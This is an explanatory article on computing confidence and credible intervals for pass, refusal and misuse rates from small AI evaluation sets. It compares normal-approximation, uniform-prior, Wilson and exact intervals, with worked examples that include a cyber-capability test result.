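# Interval estimates for pass and refusal rates on small AI test sets

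## What a rate measured on a small test set can tell us

In an AI evaluation, a model works through a set of items (prompts, questions or tasks), and a grader marks each result as pass or fail, or as refusal or compliance. The headline figure is usually a rate. A pass rate is the share of tasks the model completes, a refusal rate is the share of requests it declines, and a misuse rate is the share of harmful requests it complies with.

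People usually use a rate measured on a test set to estimate how a model will behave on similar items outside it. For example, a developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how often it will comply with harmful requests of a given kind, including ones nobody tried. That long-run share is the true rate. With many thousands of well-chosen items, the observed rate is very close to the true rate. But many evaluations have fewer than a hundred items, and then the two can differ widely by chance alone. An interval estimate is a range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well.

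In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested a model from Anthropic on a simulated corporate network the institute had built. An attacker can take over the network in 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. In a second, hypothetical example, a model receives 50 harmful prompts and complies with 0 of them.

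The observed rates of 30% and 0% may be far from the true rates. A month later, the institute tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model) on the same network, and it finished 6 of 10 attempts, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The observed rate had doubled, but a model with a fixed true rate of 45% would finish three or fewer attempts in 27% of ten-attempt tests and six or more in 26% of them, so both results could easily come from a model that had not changed. The counts of 3 and 6 are therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. It probably is, though, because it also finished 3 of 10 attempts on a second simulated network that no earlier model had finished.

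### The binomial model

Working out how far chance can move a count requires some account of how the count arises. The usual one, the binomial model, treats every trial as a toss of the same biased coin. Write θ for the true rate, n for the number of trials and s for the number of successes. Then

P(s successes) = [n! / (s! (n − s)!)] × θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n − s)

The bracketed term is the number of orders in which s successes and n − s failures can occur, and the rest is the probability of any one such order. For θ = 0.3 and n = 10, the probability of exactly three successes is 120 × 0.027 × 0.0824, or 0.267. A ten-attempt test therefore produces an observed rate of 30% only about one time in four, even when the true rate is 30%.

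Under the model, the trials are independent, meaning that for a given true rate, the result of one trial gives no information about the result of another. Each trial also has the same chance θ of success. Both assumptions are plausible for the network attack, where the trials are repeated runs at a single task, as long as nothing carries over from one run to the next.

Assuming a common rate for the 50 harmful prompts needs more argument, because some prompts are surely easier to refuse than others. The assumption still holds if the evaluator draws each prompt at random from a large pool, because before each draw the chance that the prompt will produce compliance is the pool's average. Evaluators rarely work that way. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks (published test sets) for language models and found that 17.1% drew at least some items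 at random and 7.0% relied on random sampling alone.

### Coverage, and two kinds of interval

Suppose that the true rate on the simulated network is 30%, and that 1,000 teams each run the ten-attempt test. About 28 teams will see no successes, and about 100 will see five. Each team then uses the same rule to turn its count into an interval. The rule's coverage is the share of those intervals that contain 30%. If coverage is 95%, about 950 of the intervals will contain the true rate and about 50 will not, but no team can tell from its own data whether its interval does.

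A confidence interval comes from a rule designed to produce intervals that contain the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%. That percentage describes the rule rather than any single interval, because once a team has computed an interval of, say, 10% to 60%, the true rate either lies inside it or does not.

To compute a credible interval, the analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible true rates chosen before seeing any data. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Bayes's rule then multiplies the prior probability of each rate by the probability of the observed count at that rate, and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The result is the posterior, and a 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of it. Given the prior, the analyst may say that the true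 rate has a 95% chance of lying in this range, which is what most readers wrongly take a confidence interval to mean.

Credible intervals, like confidence intervals, can be judged by their coverage. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compares both kinds on this measure.

### The normal-approximation interval

The interval that most people learn first relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT of that title), according to which the average of many independent draws follows, approximately, a bell-shaped normal curve. A single pass-or-fail result has variance θ(1 − θ), so the average of n results has variance θ(1 − θ)/n. Nobody knows θ, so the observed rate p = s/n stands in for it. Since 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, the interval is

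p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

This is standard practice. Bowyer and colleagues list several recent works that recommend or use it, including Meta's report on its Llama 3 models.

For 3 of 10, the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 / 10 = 0.021, its square root is 0.145, and 1.96 times that is 0.284, so the interval runs from 1.6% to 58.4%. It is very wide, as it should be, because ten attempts are too few to estimate a rate precisely.

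For 0 of 50, the same steps give √(0 × 1 / 50) = 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean that the model never complies. Fifty prompts can't show that, because a model that complies with 2% of such prompts would comply with none in 36% of 50-prompt tests. A score of 50 of 50 has the same problem, with an interval from 100% to 100%.

When the observed rate is close to 0% or 100%, the interval can include impossible values. One success in ten, for example, gives an interval from −8.6% to 28.6%. Bowyer and colleagues show that the lower limit falls below zero whenever the observed rate is above zero but less than 1/(1 + n/1.96²). That threshold is about 28% for ten trials and 7% for fifty, so one, two or three compliances in 50 prompts give a negative lower limit. On a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, they found both impossible limits and zero-width intervals for the scores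 of actual models. An evaluator can cut off a negative limit at zero, but there is no similar fix for a zero-width interval.

It would be tempting to write these off as curiosities of extreme results and keep the formula for the middle. The 1,000 teams show why that is too generous. Here are their counts, at a true rate of 30%, with the interval that each count produces:

| Successes in 10 | Teams out of 1,000 | Normal-approximation interval | Contains 30%? |
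|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 0% to 0% | no |
| 1 | 121 | −8.6% to 28.6% | no |
| 2 | 233 | −4.8% to 44.8% | yes |
| 3 | 267 | 1.6% to 58.4% | yes |
| 4 | 200 | 9.6% to 70.4% | yes |
| 5 | 103 | 19.0% to 81.0% | yes |
| 6 | 37 | 29.6% to 90.4% | yes |
| 7 | 9 | 41.6% to 98.4% | no |
| 8 or more | 2 | 55% or higher at the lower limit | no |

Only 840 of the 1,000 intervals contain the true rate, so the actual coverage is 84% rather than the stated 95%. Of the 160 intervals that miss, 149 lie too low. These errors come from substituting p for θ. A team that happens to see few successes gets both an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow.

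The interval is less reliable for rates near zero, where safety testers hope the misuse rate will be. With 50 prompts and a true misuse rate of 2%, the interval contains the true rate in about 64% of tests, and nearly all the misses come from tests that record no misuse.

Both figures give coverage at a single true rate. Average coverage over many possible true rates is a less demanding measure. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates evenly from the range 0 to 1 and simulated 200 tests at each rate for each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. With 100 items, the 95% normal-approximation interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They regard such shortfalls as close to catastrophic, which seems strong for 2.5 percentage points. But the interval can miss much more often when the true rate is low. At a true misuse rate of 2%, a test of 100 prompts finds no misuse 13% of the time,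 and the interval then has zero width and excludes the true rate.

Bowyer and colleagues accept the formula for benchmarks with thousands of items. They decline to say how many items are enough to use it safely, because they think the number depends too much on the case.

### Why test sets are small

Many well-known large benchmarks consist of fairly simple questions that current models answer almost perfectly. Evaluators have moved on to harder, more specialised items, which cost more. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath.

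Running a test can be expensive. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at its simulated network, and some models in its comparison got only five attempts with that limit.

The table below gives the sizes of ten test sets. The first six sizes are from Bowyer and colleagues. The other four, for sets that measure refusal or misuse, are from Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The last column gives the normal-approximation margin at an observed rate of 50%, where the formula works best.

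| Test set | Content | Items | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | competition mathematics | 15 | ±25 |
| LiveBench | mixed tasks, regularly updated | about 55 per task | ±13 |
| MLE-bench | machine-learning competitions | 75 | ±11 |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | about 300 | ±6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | software repairs | 500 | ±4 |
| CUAD | legal contracts | 510 | ±4 |
| XSTest | safe prompts, to detect needless refusals | 250 | ±6 |
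| StrongREJECT | harmful prompts | 313 | ±6 |
| HarmBench | harmful prompts | 400 | ±5 |
| AdvBench | harmful prompts | 520 | ±4 |

The total size of some of these sets can mislead, because rates reported by category rest on very small counts. FrontierMath's problems, for example, fall into 23 categories, a few of which contain fewer than three problems.

### How rarely anyone reports an interval

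Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, writes that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. The figure comes from Bean and colleagues, who made the narrower claim that 16.0% of 445 articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The articles appeared at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, so the figure does not cover later work or benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that repeats the figure, sensibly cautions that it does not mean every reported difference between models is noise.

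Smaller reviews had similar findings. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) examined evaluations of AI systems used in hiring and found that 21 of 28 reports of results gave a single figure with no measure of variability. In a preliminary look at nine public safety disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that stated both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a rate of harmful output. Leaving out the counts is more damaging than leaving out the interval, because a reader who has the counts can compute the interval. For example, the AI Security Institute gives no interval for its result of 3 of 10, but a reader can calculate one from those numbers.

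Arawjo scored eight prompts for the same sorting job on 120 support tickets, then drew 5,000 random sets of 20 tickets from those. Someone who looked only at which prompt scored highest in a set would have chosen an inferior one 43% of the time.

### Where the views part

Nobody in this literature defends a zero-width interval. Some prefer to compute nothing for the smallest test sets. Arawjo's software does not report statistics on fewer than 15 items, so it would return nothing for 3 of 10, whereas Bowyer and colleagues test their methods on as few as three items. Those who do want an interval disagree largely about what coverage to require. A method can reach 95% coverage at every possible true rate, or it can reach 95% on average and fall short at some rates. The first requirement is stricter and produces wider intervals.

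The choice of prior, meaning what to assume about the rate before seeing the data, is just as contested. A uniform prior treats a misuse rate of 90% as being as plausible as one of 1%, which few people believe of a model trained to refuse. When the count is 0 of 50, the prior can still affect the result considerably.

Other disputes concern the test items. If someone wrote the 50 harmful prompts by rewording five originals, the results may carry little more information than five prompts would, and a formula that uses n = 50 will give an interval that is too narrow.

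A measured rate also applies only to the kind of items tested. The 3 of 10 comes from attempts on one simulated network without active defenders, and the AI Security Institute says it cannot tell from this whether the model could attack a well-defended system. A thousand more attempts on the same network would make the interval much narrower but would not answer that question.

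## The case for add-one estimates and a uniform prior

One alternative to the normal-approximation interval starts by adding two imaginary results to the data, one success and one failure. Three successes in 10 attempts become 4 in 12, which moves the estimated rate from 30% to 33.3%. No compliances in 50 prompts become 1 in 52, which moves the estimate from 0% to 1.9%. In general, s successes in n trials give the add-one estimate

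(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Defenders of the add-one estimate argue that it follows by ordinary probability from a single assumption, the uniform prior, even though it looks like a fudge. The same assumption also gives a full posterior, and therefore an interval, called the uniform-prior interval.

### Bayes, Laplace and the sunrise

Thomas Bayes, an English minister, died in 1761 without publishing his essay on the problem, and his friend Richard Price had it printed. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, argues that Bayes had the main results by 1749. A book published that year credits an unnamed "ingenious Friend" with the solution, and a notebook of Bayes's from the late 1740s contains a proof of one of his rules. Zabell thinks Bayes may have been answering David Hume's challenge to reasoning from past experience, published in 1748.

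According to Price, Bayes came to think that some readers might not find his starting assumption reasonable, so he moved his reasons for it out of the mathematics and into a separate note.

Pierre-Simon Laplace reached the same method in 1774, apparently without knowing of Bayes's essay. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, calls Laplace's paper the first widely read presentation of inverse probability, or reasoning from observed results back to their causes. A few years later, in *Mémoire sur les probabilités*, Laplace discussed how past events influence the probability of future ones, a subject he thought depended on "a very delicate metaphysics".

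Laplace's best-known example is the sunrise. After n successes in n trials, the add-one estimate is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or odds of n + 1 to 1. Laplace counted 1,826,213 days in five thousand years of history and concluded that one could bet 1,826,214 to 1 on the sun rising tomorrow. Zabell writes that this has perhaps earned him more ridicule than anything else he wrote. But Laplace added that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident. The formula is meant for someone who knows only the count and nothing else about the process.

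A more serious objection is that a uniform prior can leave a claim about all cases improbable even when every observed case supports it. Suppose that every possible number of refusals in a pool of N prompts is equally likely beforehand, and that the model then refuses all n prompts an evaluator draws from the pool. C. D. Broad showed in 1918 that the estimate for the next prompt is still (n + 1)/(n + 2), whatever the size of the pool, a result Prevost and L'Huilier had derived in 1799. But the probability that the model would refuse all N prompts is only (n + 1)/(N + 1). After 50 refusals from a pool of 1,000 prompts, this probability is 51/1,001, or about 5%.

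As the pool grows, this probability falls towards zero, so no number of sunrises could make it likely that the sun will always rise. Philosophers saw this as a serious setback for Laplace's approach. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses an alternative from 1932 that avoids the problem. For a safety test, though, the result seems about right, because fifty refusals are poor evidence that a model will never comply.

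### From a count to a posterior

Under the uniform prior, the probability density is 1 at every rate between 0 and 1. Bayes's rule multiplies it by the binomial probability of the observed count. The number of possible orders, n!/(s!(n − s)!), is the same for every θ, so it cancels when the analyst rescales. What remains is a curve with the shape

θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n − s)

To turn this into a probability distribution, the analyst divides it by the area under it. There is a way to find that area without calculus. Throw n + 1 balls at random onto a line of length 1. Let the position of the first ball be θ, and count each later ball as a success if it lands to the left of the first. The number of successes then follows the binomial model with a uniformly distributed rate. But all the balls are alike, so the first is equally likely to end up leftmost, second from the left, and so on through all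 n + 1 places. Each count from 0 to n therefore has probability 1/(n + 1). Dividing by the number of orders gives the area:

s! (n − s)! / (n + 1)!

In concrete terms, the uniform prior is the prior of someone who, before a test of any length, thinks every possible number of passes or refusals equally likely.

The posterior density is therefore

[(n + 1)! / (s! (n − s)!)] × θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n − s)

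The posterior is a Beta distribution, one of a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The curve for Beta(a, b) is proportional to θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1), so the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1) and the posterior after s successes in n trials is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s). Each success adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b.

The posterior mean is the area under the posterior density multiplied by θ. The extra θ turns s into s + 1 and n into n + 1 in the area formula, and the factorials cancel to leave (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is the add-one estimate. This is also the probability that the next trial succeeds, which is why it is known as Laplace's rule of succession.

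Multiplying by θ twice gives the mean of θ², which is (s + 1)(s + 2)/((n + 2)(n + 3)). Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance. With m for the mean, it simplifies to

m(1 − m) / (n + 3)

The mean can also be written as a weighted average of the observed rate and one half:

(s + 1)/(n + 2) = [n/(n + 2)] × (s/n) + [2/(n + 2)] × ½

With ten trials, the add-one estimate gives the observed rate a weight of 10/12 and one half a weight of 2/12. With 500 trials, the weight on one half is only 0.4%. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Don't Pass@k* that this pull towards one half never changes a ranking if every model has had the same number of trials. The ranking can change if the numbers differ. For example, a model with 1 success in 1 trial has a higher observed rate than a model with 9 in 10, but a lower add-one estimate (67% against 83%).

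The equal-tailed 95% interval runs from the posterior's 2.5% quantile, the rate below which 2.5% of the posterior lies, to its 97.5% quantile. These quantiles usually have no simple formula, but anyone with a binomial calculator can check them, because the share of the posterior below a rate x equals the chance of at least s + 1 successes in n + 1 trials when the true rate is x.

### The interval for 3 of 10

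Claude Mythos Preview took over the simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, so its posterior is Beta(4, 8). The mean is 4/12, or 33.3%. The variance is 0.333 × 0.667 / 13 = 0.0171, which gives a standard deviation of 13.1 points. A few lines of Python compute the rest:

```python
from scipy.stats import beta

s, n = 3, 10
posterior = beta(1 + s, 1 + n - s)
print(posterior.mean())          # 0.333
print(posterior.interval(0.95))  # 0.109 to 0.610
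```

The interval runs from 10.9% to 61.0%. As a check, the chance of four or more successes in 11 trials is 2.5% if the true rate is 10.9%, and the chance of three or fewer is 2.5% if the true rate is 61.0%.

The posterior answers other questions as well. For example, the probability that the model succeeds more than half the time is 11%.

The table compares the two methods on this result and on three that gave the normal approximation trouble.

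| Result | Normal-approximation interval | Uniform-prior interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 1.6% to 58.4% | 10.9% to 61.0% |
| 1 of 10 | −8.6% to 28.6% | 2.3% to 41.3% |
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0.05% to 7.0% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 93.0% to 99.95% |

Bowyer and colleagues emphasize this practical advantage. The limits can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, because a Beta distribution puts no probability there. The interval also can't shrink to zero width, because the posterior has some spread after any finite number of trials.

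The lower limit for 0 of 50 is a little odd because it excludes a rate of exactly zero. An equal-tailed interval always does this, since it cuts 2.5% of the probability off each end. An evaluator who wants to keep zero in the range can cut the whole 5% off the top, which gives 0% to 5.7%.

### Why the coverage is exact on average

The main theoretical argument for the method is a guarantee about average coverage. If true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 95% uniform-prior intervals contain the true rate in exactly 95% of tests, whatever the number of trials.

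The proof is short. Imagine a long series of tests. In each one, chance picks a true rate θ uniformly, and the test then produces a count s. Among the tests that end with a particular count, the true rates follow the posterior for that count. The interval for that count, I(s), holds 95% of the posterior, so it contains the true rate in 95% of those tests. The same is true for every other count, and therefore for all the tests together:

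P(θ in I(s)) = Σ P(s) × P(θ in I(s), given s) = Σ [1/(n + 1)] × 0.95 = 0.95

The sum runs over the n + 1 possible counts. Grouping the same tests by true rate instead of by count doesn't change the total, so the coverage averaged over all true rates is also 95%.

Nothing here depends on n being large. Take a test with a single trial. A failure gives an interval from 1.3% to 84.2%, and a success gives one from 15.8% to 98.7%. What happens depends on the true rate:

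- Between 15.8% and 84.2%, both intervals contain it, so coverage is 100%.
- Between 1.3% and 15.8%, only the interval for a failure contains it. Coverage is then the chance of a failure, which is between 84% and 99%. The same happens in reverse between 84.2% and 98.7%.
- Below 1.3% or above 98.7%, neither interval contains it, and coverage is zero.

The interval's coverage averages 95% over all rates, but it could be poor for a model with a very low misuse rate. Coverage also varies with the rate on larger tests, but less.

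In the main simulation by Bowyer and colleagues, uniform-prior intervals had almost exactly the stated coverage at every test size. This result mostly confirms that their code works, because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which mathematically guarantees the stated coverage.

Their additional simulations are more informative. They drew true rates from distributions concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%, but still used the uniform prior in the analysis. The intervals were too wide, which is the safer kind of error, and the problem faded fairly quickly as the number of items grew. But none of these distributions has much weight below 5%, where developers would hope a misuse rate lies.

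Even if nobody thinks true rates are uniformly distributed, Bowyer and colleagues favor a uniform prior because they want the error bars to depend only on the benchmark results and not on the analyst's opinion of the model. A more specific prior can give a narrower interval, but they point out that the information needed to choose one well is usually missing or unreliable. This is a good argument for a shared default, though it is less persuasive when the data are so few that the default itself has a large effect on the result.

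### Comparing two models

Once an analyst has a posterior for each of two models, comparing them is easy. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts on the same network, so its posterior is Beta(7, 5). The following code draws 100,000 pairs of rates from the two posteriors:

```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng()
old = rng.beta(4, 8, 100_000)
new = rng.beta(7, 5, 100_000)
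print((new > old).mean())                      # about 0.90
print(np.percentile(new - old, [2.5, 97.5]))   # about -0.13 and 0.60
```

The newer checkpoint has the higher rate in 90% of the pairs, so it has a 90% probability of being better. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +60 percentage points. It includes zero even though the probability is 90%, because an equal-tailed 95% interval excludes zero only when that probability exceeds 97.5%.

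Bowyer and colleagues count this kind of statement as a key benefit of the Bayesian approach. Confidence intervals can't provide it because they don't assign probabilities to true rates.

The 90% figure depends on the priors. Using a separate uniform prior for each checkpoint assumes that they are unrelated models whose rates differ, on average, by a third of the range from 0 to 100%. Two versions of the same model are probably closer than that, and a prior that favoured small differences would give a lower figure. The 90% also accounts only for chance in the twenty attempts, not for any change in how the institute ran them.

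The same draws give an interval for any other comparison, such as the commonly used odds ratio, which divides one model's odds of success by the other's. Here the observed value is (6/4)/(3/7), or 3.5. The normal approximation for a difference does not apply to the odds ratio. The standard alternative, based on Fisher's exact test, is valid but often useless for small tests. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, it produced an infinitely wide interval in 17% of comparisons with 10 items per model, and in 43.5% with 3.

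If both models answer the same questions, their results will usually agree more often than they would by chance, because a hard question is hard for both. Bowyer and colleagues therefore add a third unknown, the correlation between the two models' results. They draw many combinations of the two rates and the correlation from the prior, weight each combination by how well it predicts the data, and compute the interval from the weighted draws. This usually gives a narrower interval than treating the models separately, although they consider the separate analysis simpler and reasonable.

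### Graded outcomes and F-scores

Graders often use more than two marks, such as refusal, partial compliance and full compliance for replies to harmful requests. The natural extension of the uniform prior to three marks is the uniform Dirichlet distribution, Dirichlet(1, 1, 1), which treats every combination of three shares that add up to 1 as equally plausible. The update is again addition, with each mark's count added to its parameter. Hariri and colleagues build their evaluation method on this prior and include refusal among their suggested categories.

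Suppose a model answers 20 harmful prompts, and the evaluator scores each refusal 0, each partial compliance 0.5 and each full compliance 1.

| Outcome | Count | Count plus one | Estimated share | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 14 | 15 | 65% | 0 |
| Partly complies | 4 | 5 | 22% | 0.5 |
| Complies | 2 | 3 | 13% | 1 |

The observed average score is 4/20, or 0.20. The posterior mean is (5 × 0.5 + 3 × 1)/23 = 0.239. For the variance, take the mean of the squared points, subtract the square of the mean, and divide by one more than the total of the adjusted counts:

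(4.25/23 − 0.239²) / 24 = 0.0053

The standard deviation is therefore 0.073. Hariri and colleagues derive this formula for a more general design in which a model attempts each question several times and each question has its own Dirichlet distribution. The result's implications for questions outside the test are less straightforward.

The extension casts doubt on the idea that a uniform prior assumes nothing, because each category adds one imaginary result. If the evaluator had merged the first two rows and recorded only whether the model fully complied, the estimate would be 3/22 (13.6%) instead of 3/23 (13.0%). That difference is small, but with a ten-grade scale and the same 20 prompts, imaginary results would make up a third of the total, and the estimates would depend noticeably on how finely the grader had divided the scale.

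Dirichlet distributions also work for F-scores, which evaluators use to judge classifiers. Suppose a filter meant to flag harmful requests sorts 50 requests. It flags 8 of the 12 harmful ones and 2 harmless ones. Its precision (the share of flagged requests that are harmful) is 8/10, and its recall (the share of harmful requests that it flags) is 8/12. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.73.

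An F1 score isn't a simple average of item results, so the normal-approximation formula doesn't apply to it directly. Bowyer and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 report leaves out intervals for such measures. Their method adds one to each of the four counts (for this filter, 8 correct flags, 2 false alarms, 4 misses and 36 requests correctly let through), draws sets of shares from the resulting Dirichlet distribution, and computes F1 for each draw. This gives a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.86. The main alternative is the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results. In their simulations, its intervals contained the true score too rarely, but here too they drew the true values from the prior that their method assumes.

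### Adding one is not enough to make an interval

It is easy to confuse the uniform-prior interval with a shortcut that adds one success and one failure and then applies the normal approximation to the new counts. For 3 of 10, the shortcut takes 4/12 and computes

0.333 ± 1.96 × √( 0.333 × 0.667 / 12 )

which gives 6.7% to 60.0%. The upper limit is close to that of the uniform-prior interval, but the lower limit is four points too low. For 0 of 50, the shortcut brings back an impossible negative limit.

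The simple form of the Agresti–Coull interval, which is better known than the add-one estimate, adds two successes and two failures before using the normal approximation. Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Laws of Succession* explains both rules and warns that people confuse them because both add imaginary results.

| Method | 3 of 10 | 0 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-prior interval | 10.9% to 61.0% | 0.05% to 7.0% |
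| Add one of each, then normal approximation | 6.7% to 60.0% | −1.8% to 5.7% |
| Add two of each, then normal approximation | 10.6% to 60.8% | −1.3% to 8.7% |

The add-one estimate can also mislead when someone uses it in place of the whole posterior. The blog post's example is a trick coin that has landed heads in 10 of 14 tosses. The add-one estimate for the next toss is 11/16, and squaring it gives a 47% chance of two heads in a row. The full posterior gives 48.5%, because a head on the first toss is evidence that the coin favours heads.

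The error becomes serious over a longer run. Suppose a model has refused all 50 harmful prompts in a test, and a developer wants to know the chance that it will refuse the next 50. The add-one estimate for a single refusal is 51/52, and raising that to the 50th power gives 38%. The correct answer under the uniform prior is 51/101, or just over 50%.

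## The case for Wilson and exact intervals, and how often each kind contains the true rate

The uniform-prior interval guarantees its stated coverage only on average over all true rates from 0 to 1. But an evaluator tests one model with one true rate, and in safety tests that rate is usually close to 0% or 100%. If a method's intervals often miss a true misuse rate of 1%, higher coverage than necessary at a rate of 50% is little help. Many statisticians therefore want an interval to have its stated coverage at each true rate. Some require at least 95% coverage at every rate, while others accept coverage that stays close to 95%.

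### Why no method has exactly 95% coverage at every rate

A test of n items can give only n + 1 different counts, so a method can produce only n + 1 different intervals. As the true rate rises, it passes the ends of these intervals one at a time. Each time, coverage jumps up or down by the probability of the count that produces that interval.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated these jumps for the normal-approximation interval. With 100 trials, its coverage is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% but 91.1% at a true rate of 10.7%. Coverage drops because the interval for 6 successes, a result that about 4% of tests give, ends between those two rates.

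More trials don't reliably improve coverage. At a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 trials and 91.9% with 40. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% with 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% with 592 because the upper end of the interval for a single success falls below 0.5%.

Textbooks usually address this by stating when the formula is safe to use. Brown and colleagues collected the conditions given in 11 popular texts and found none of them adequate. A common one requires at least 5 expected successes and 5 expected failures. Even in very large samples that meet this condition, coverage can fall to 87.5%, and with a threshold of 10 it can still fall to 92.6%. Evaluators also can't check the condition, because the expected numbers depend on the unknown true rate.

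Some oscillation in coverage is unavoidable unless the method adds randomness, which nobody wants in a published result. But the jumps can be smaller than these, and coverage can be centred on 95% instead of lying mostly below it.

### Wilson's interval

Edwin B. Wilson published his interval in 1927. Like the standard interval, it uses the normal curve, but it computes the curve's spread differently.

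The score test decides whether a proposed rate θ is compatible with the data. It measures the distance between θ and the observed rate p in standard errors, and rejects θ if the distance is more than 1.96. Because the question is what would happen if θ were the true rate, the test computes the standard error from θ. Wilson's interval consists of all the rates that the test does not reject:

|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √( θ(1 − θ) / n )

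Statisticians call this inverting the test. The normal-approximation interval comes from the same inequality with p in place of θ under the square root.

The substitution matters a great deal for small samples. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the normal-approximation interval extends down to 1.6%. If the true rate were 1.6%, the standard error would be only 4 percentage points, and the observed 30% would be seven standard errors away. A model with that rate would succeed on three or more of ten attempts in only about one test in 2,200, so a 95% interval should exclude 1.6%.

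Squaring both sides of the inequality gives a quadratic equation for the two limits. With z for 1.96 and s for the number of successes, it is

(n + z²)θ² − (2s + z²)θ + s²/n = 0

and its solutions are

θ = [ s + z²/2 ± z × √( s(n − s)/n + z²/4 ) ] / (n + z²)

For 3 of 10, the term under the root is 2.1 + 0.96 = 3.06, and the limits are (4.92 ± 3.43)/13.84, or 10.8% and 60.3%.

The midpoint of Wilson's 95% interval is (s + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), the observed rate after adding 1.92 successes and 1.92 failures. Rounding 1.92 up to 2 gives the "add two of each" rule in the simple Agresti–Coull interval. Wilson's interval therefore also pulls estimates from small samples towards one half, although its derivation involves no prior.

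The Wilson interval always stays between 0% and 100%, and its width is never zero. With no successes in n trials, it runs from 0 to 3.84/(n + 3.84). For 0 of 50, that is 0% to 7.1%.

### The exact interval

Clopper and Pearson's interval, from 1934, does without the normal curve altogether. People call it exact because it uses binomial probabilities directly. (The name does not mean that its coverage is exactly 95%.)

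The lower limit is the rate at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would have a probability of 2.5%. For 3 of 10:

- If the true rate is 6.7%, the chance of three or more successes is 2.5%.
- If the true rate is 65.2%, the chance of three or fewer successes is 2.5%.

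The interval therefore runs from 6.7% to 65.2%. With no successes the lower limit is 0%, and with no failures the upper limit is 100%.

The exact interval's coverage can't fall below 95%, whatever the true rate θ is. The interval lies entirely above θ only when the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed is below 2.5%. The counts that meet this condition form the top end of the distribution, so their combined probability is also below 2.5%. By the same argument, the probability that the interval lies entirely below θ is under 2.5%. The interval therefore misses θ in fewer than 5% of tests.

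Exact intervals can be wider than they need to be when a test has few items. Counts are whole numbers, so the probability at each end is rarely close to 2.5% and is often much smaller. A 95% interval can therefore contain the true rate in 98% or 99% of tests.

### How the exact limits relate to the uniform prior

The exact interval involves no prior, yet its limits are quantiles of Beta distributions. The chance of at least s successes in n trials at rate x equals the share of Beta(s, n − s + 1) that lies below x. This gives a simple comparison with the uniform-prior interval:

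| Method | Lower limit: 2.5% quantile of | Upper limit: 97.5% quantile of |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) | Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) |
| Exact | Beta(s, n − s + 1) | Beta(s + 1, n − s) |

The uniform prior adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. The exact method leaves out the imaginary success when calculating the lower limit, which makes that limit lower, and leaves out the imaginary failure when calculating the upper limit, which makes that limit higher. The exact limits therefore always lie outside the uniform-prior ones.

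Bowyer and colleagues describe the exact interval as a credible interval without the uniform prior. This is slightly loose, because the formulas in their appendix show that each limit drops only half of the prior. They also mention that Fisher's exact test, which can be used to compare two models, similarly corresponds to a Bayesian analysis in which the prior for one model adds only an imaginary success and the prior for the other adds only an imaginary failure. Together, these priors are very pessimistic, which helps explain why the test gives such wide intervals.

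Here are the results for 3 successes in 10 attempts, Claude Mythos Preview's count on the simulated network. The Jeffreys interval uses a Beta(½, ½) prior, which adds half a success and half a failure.

| Method | Interval for 3 of 10 | Width, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.6% to 58.4% | 57 |
| Uniform prior | 10.9% to 61.0% | 50 |
| Wilson | 10.8% to 60.3% | 50 |
| Jeffreys | 9.3% to 60.6% | 51 |
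| Exact | 6.7% to 65.2% | 59 |

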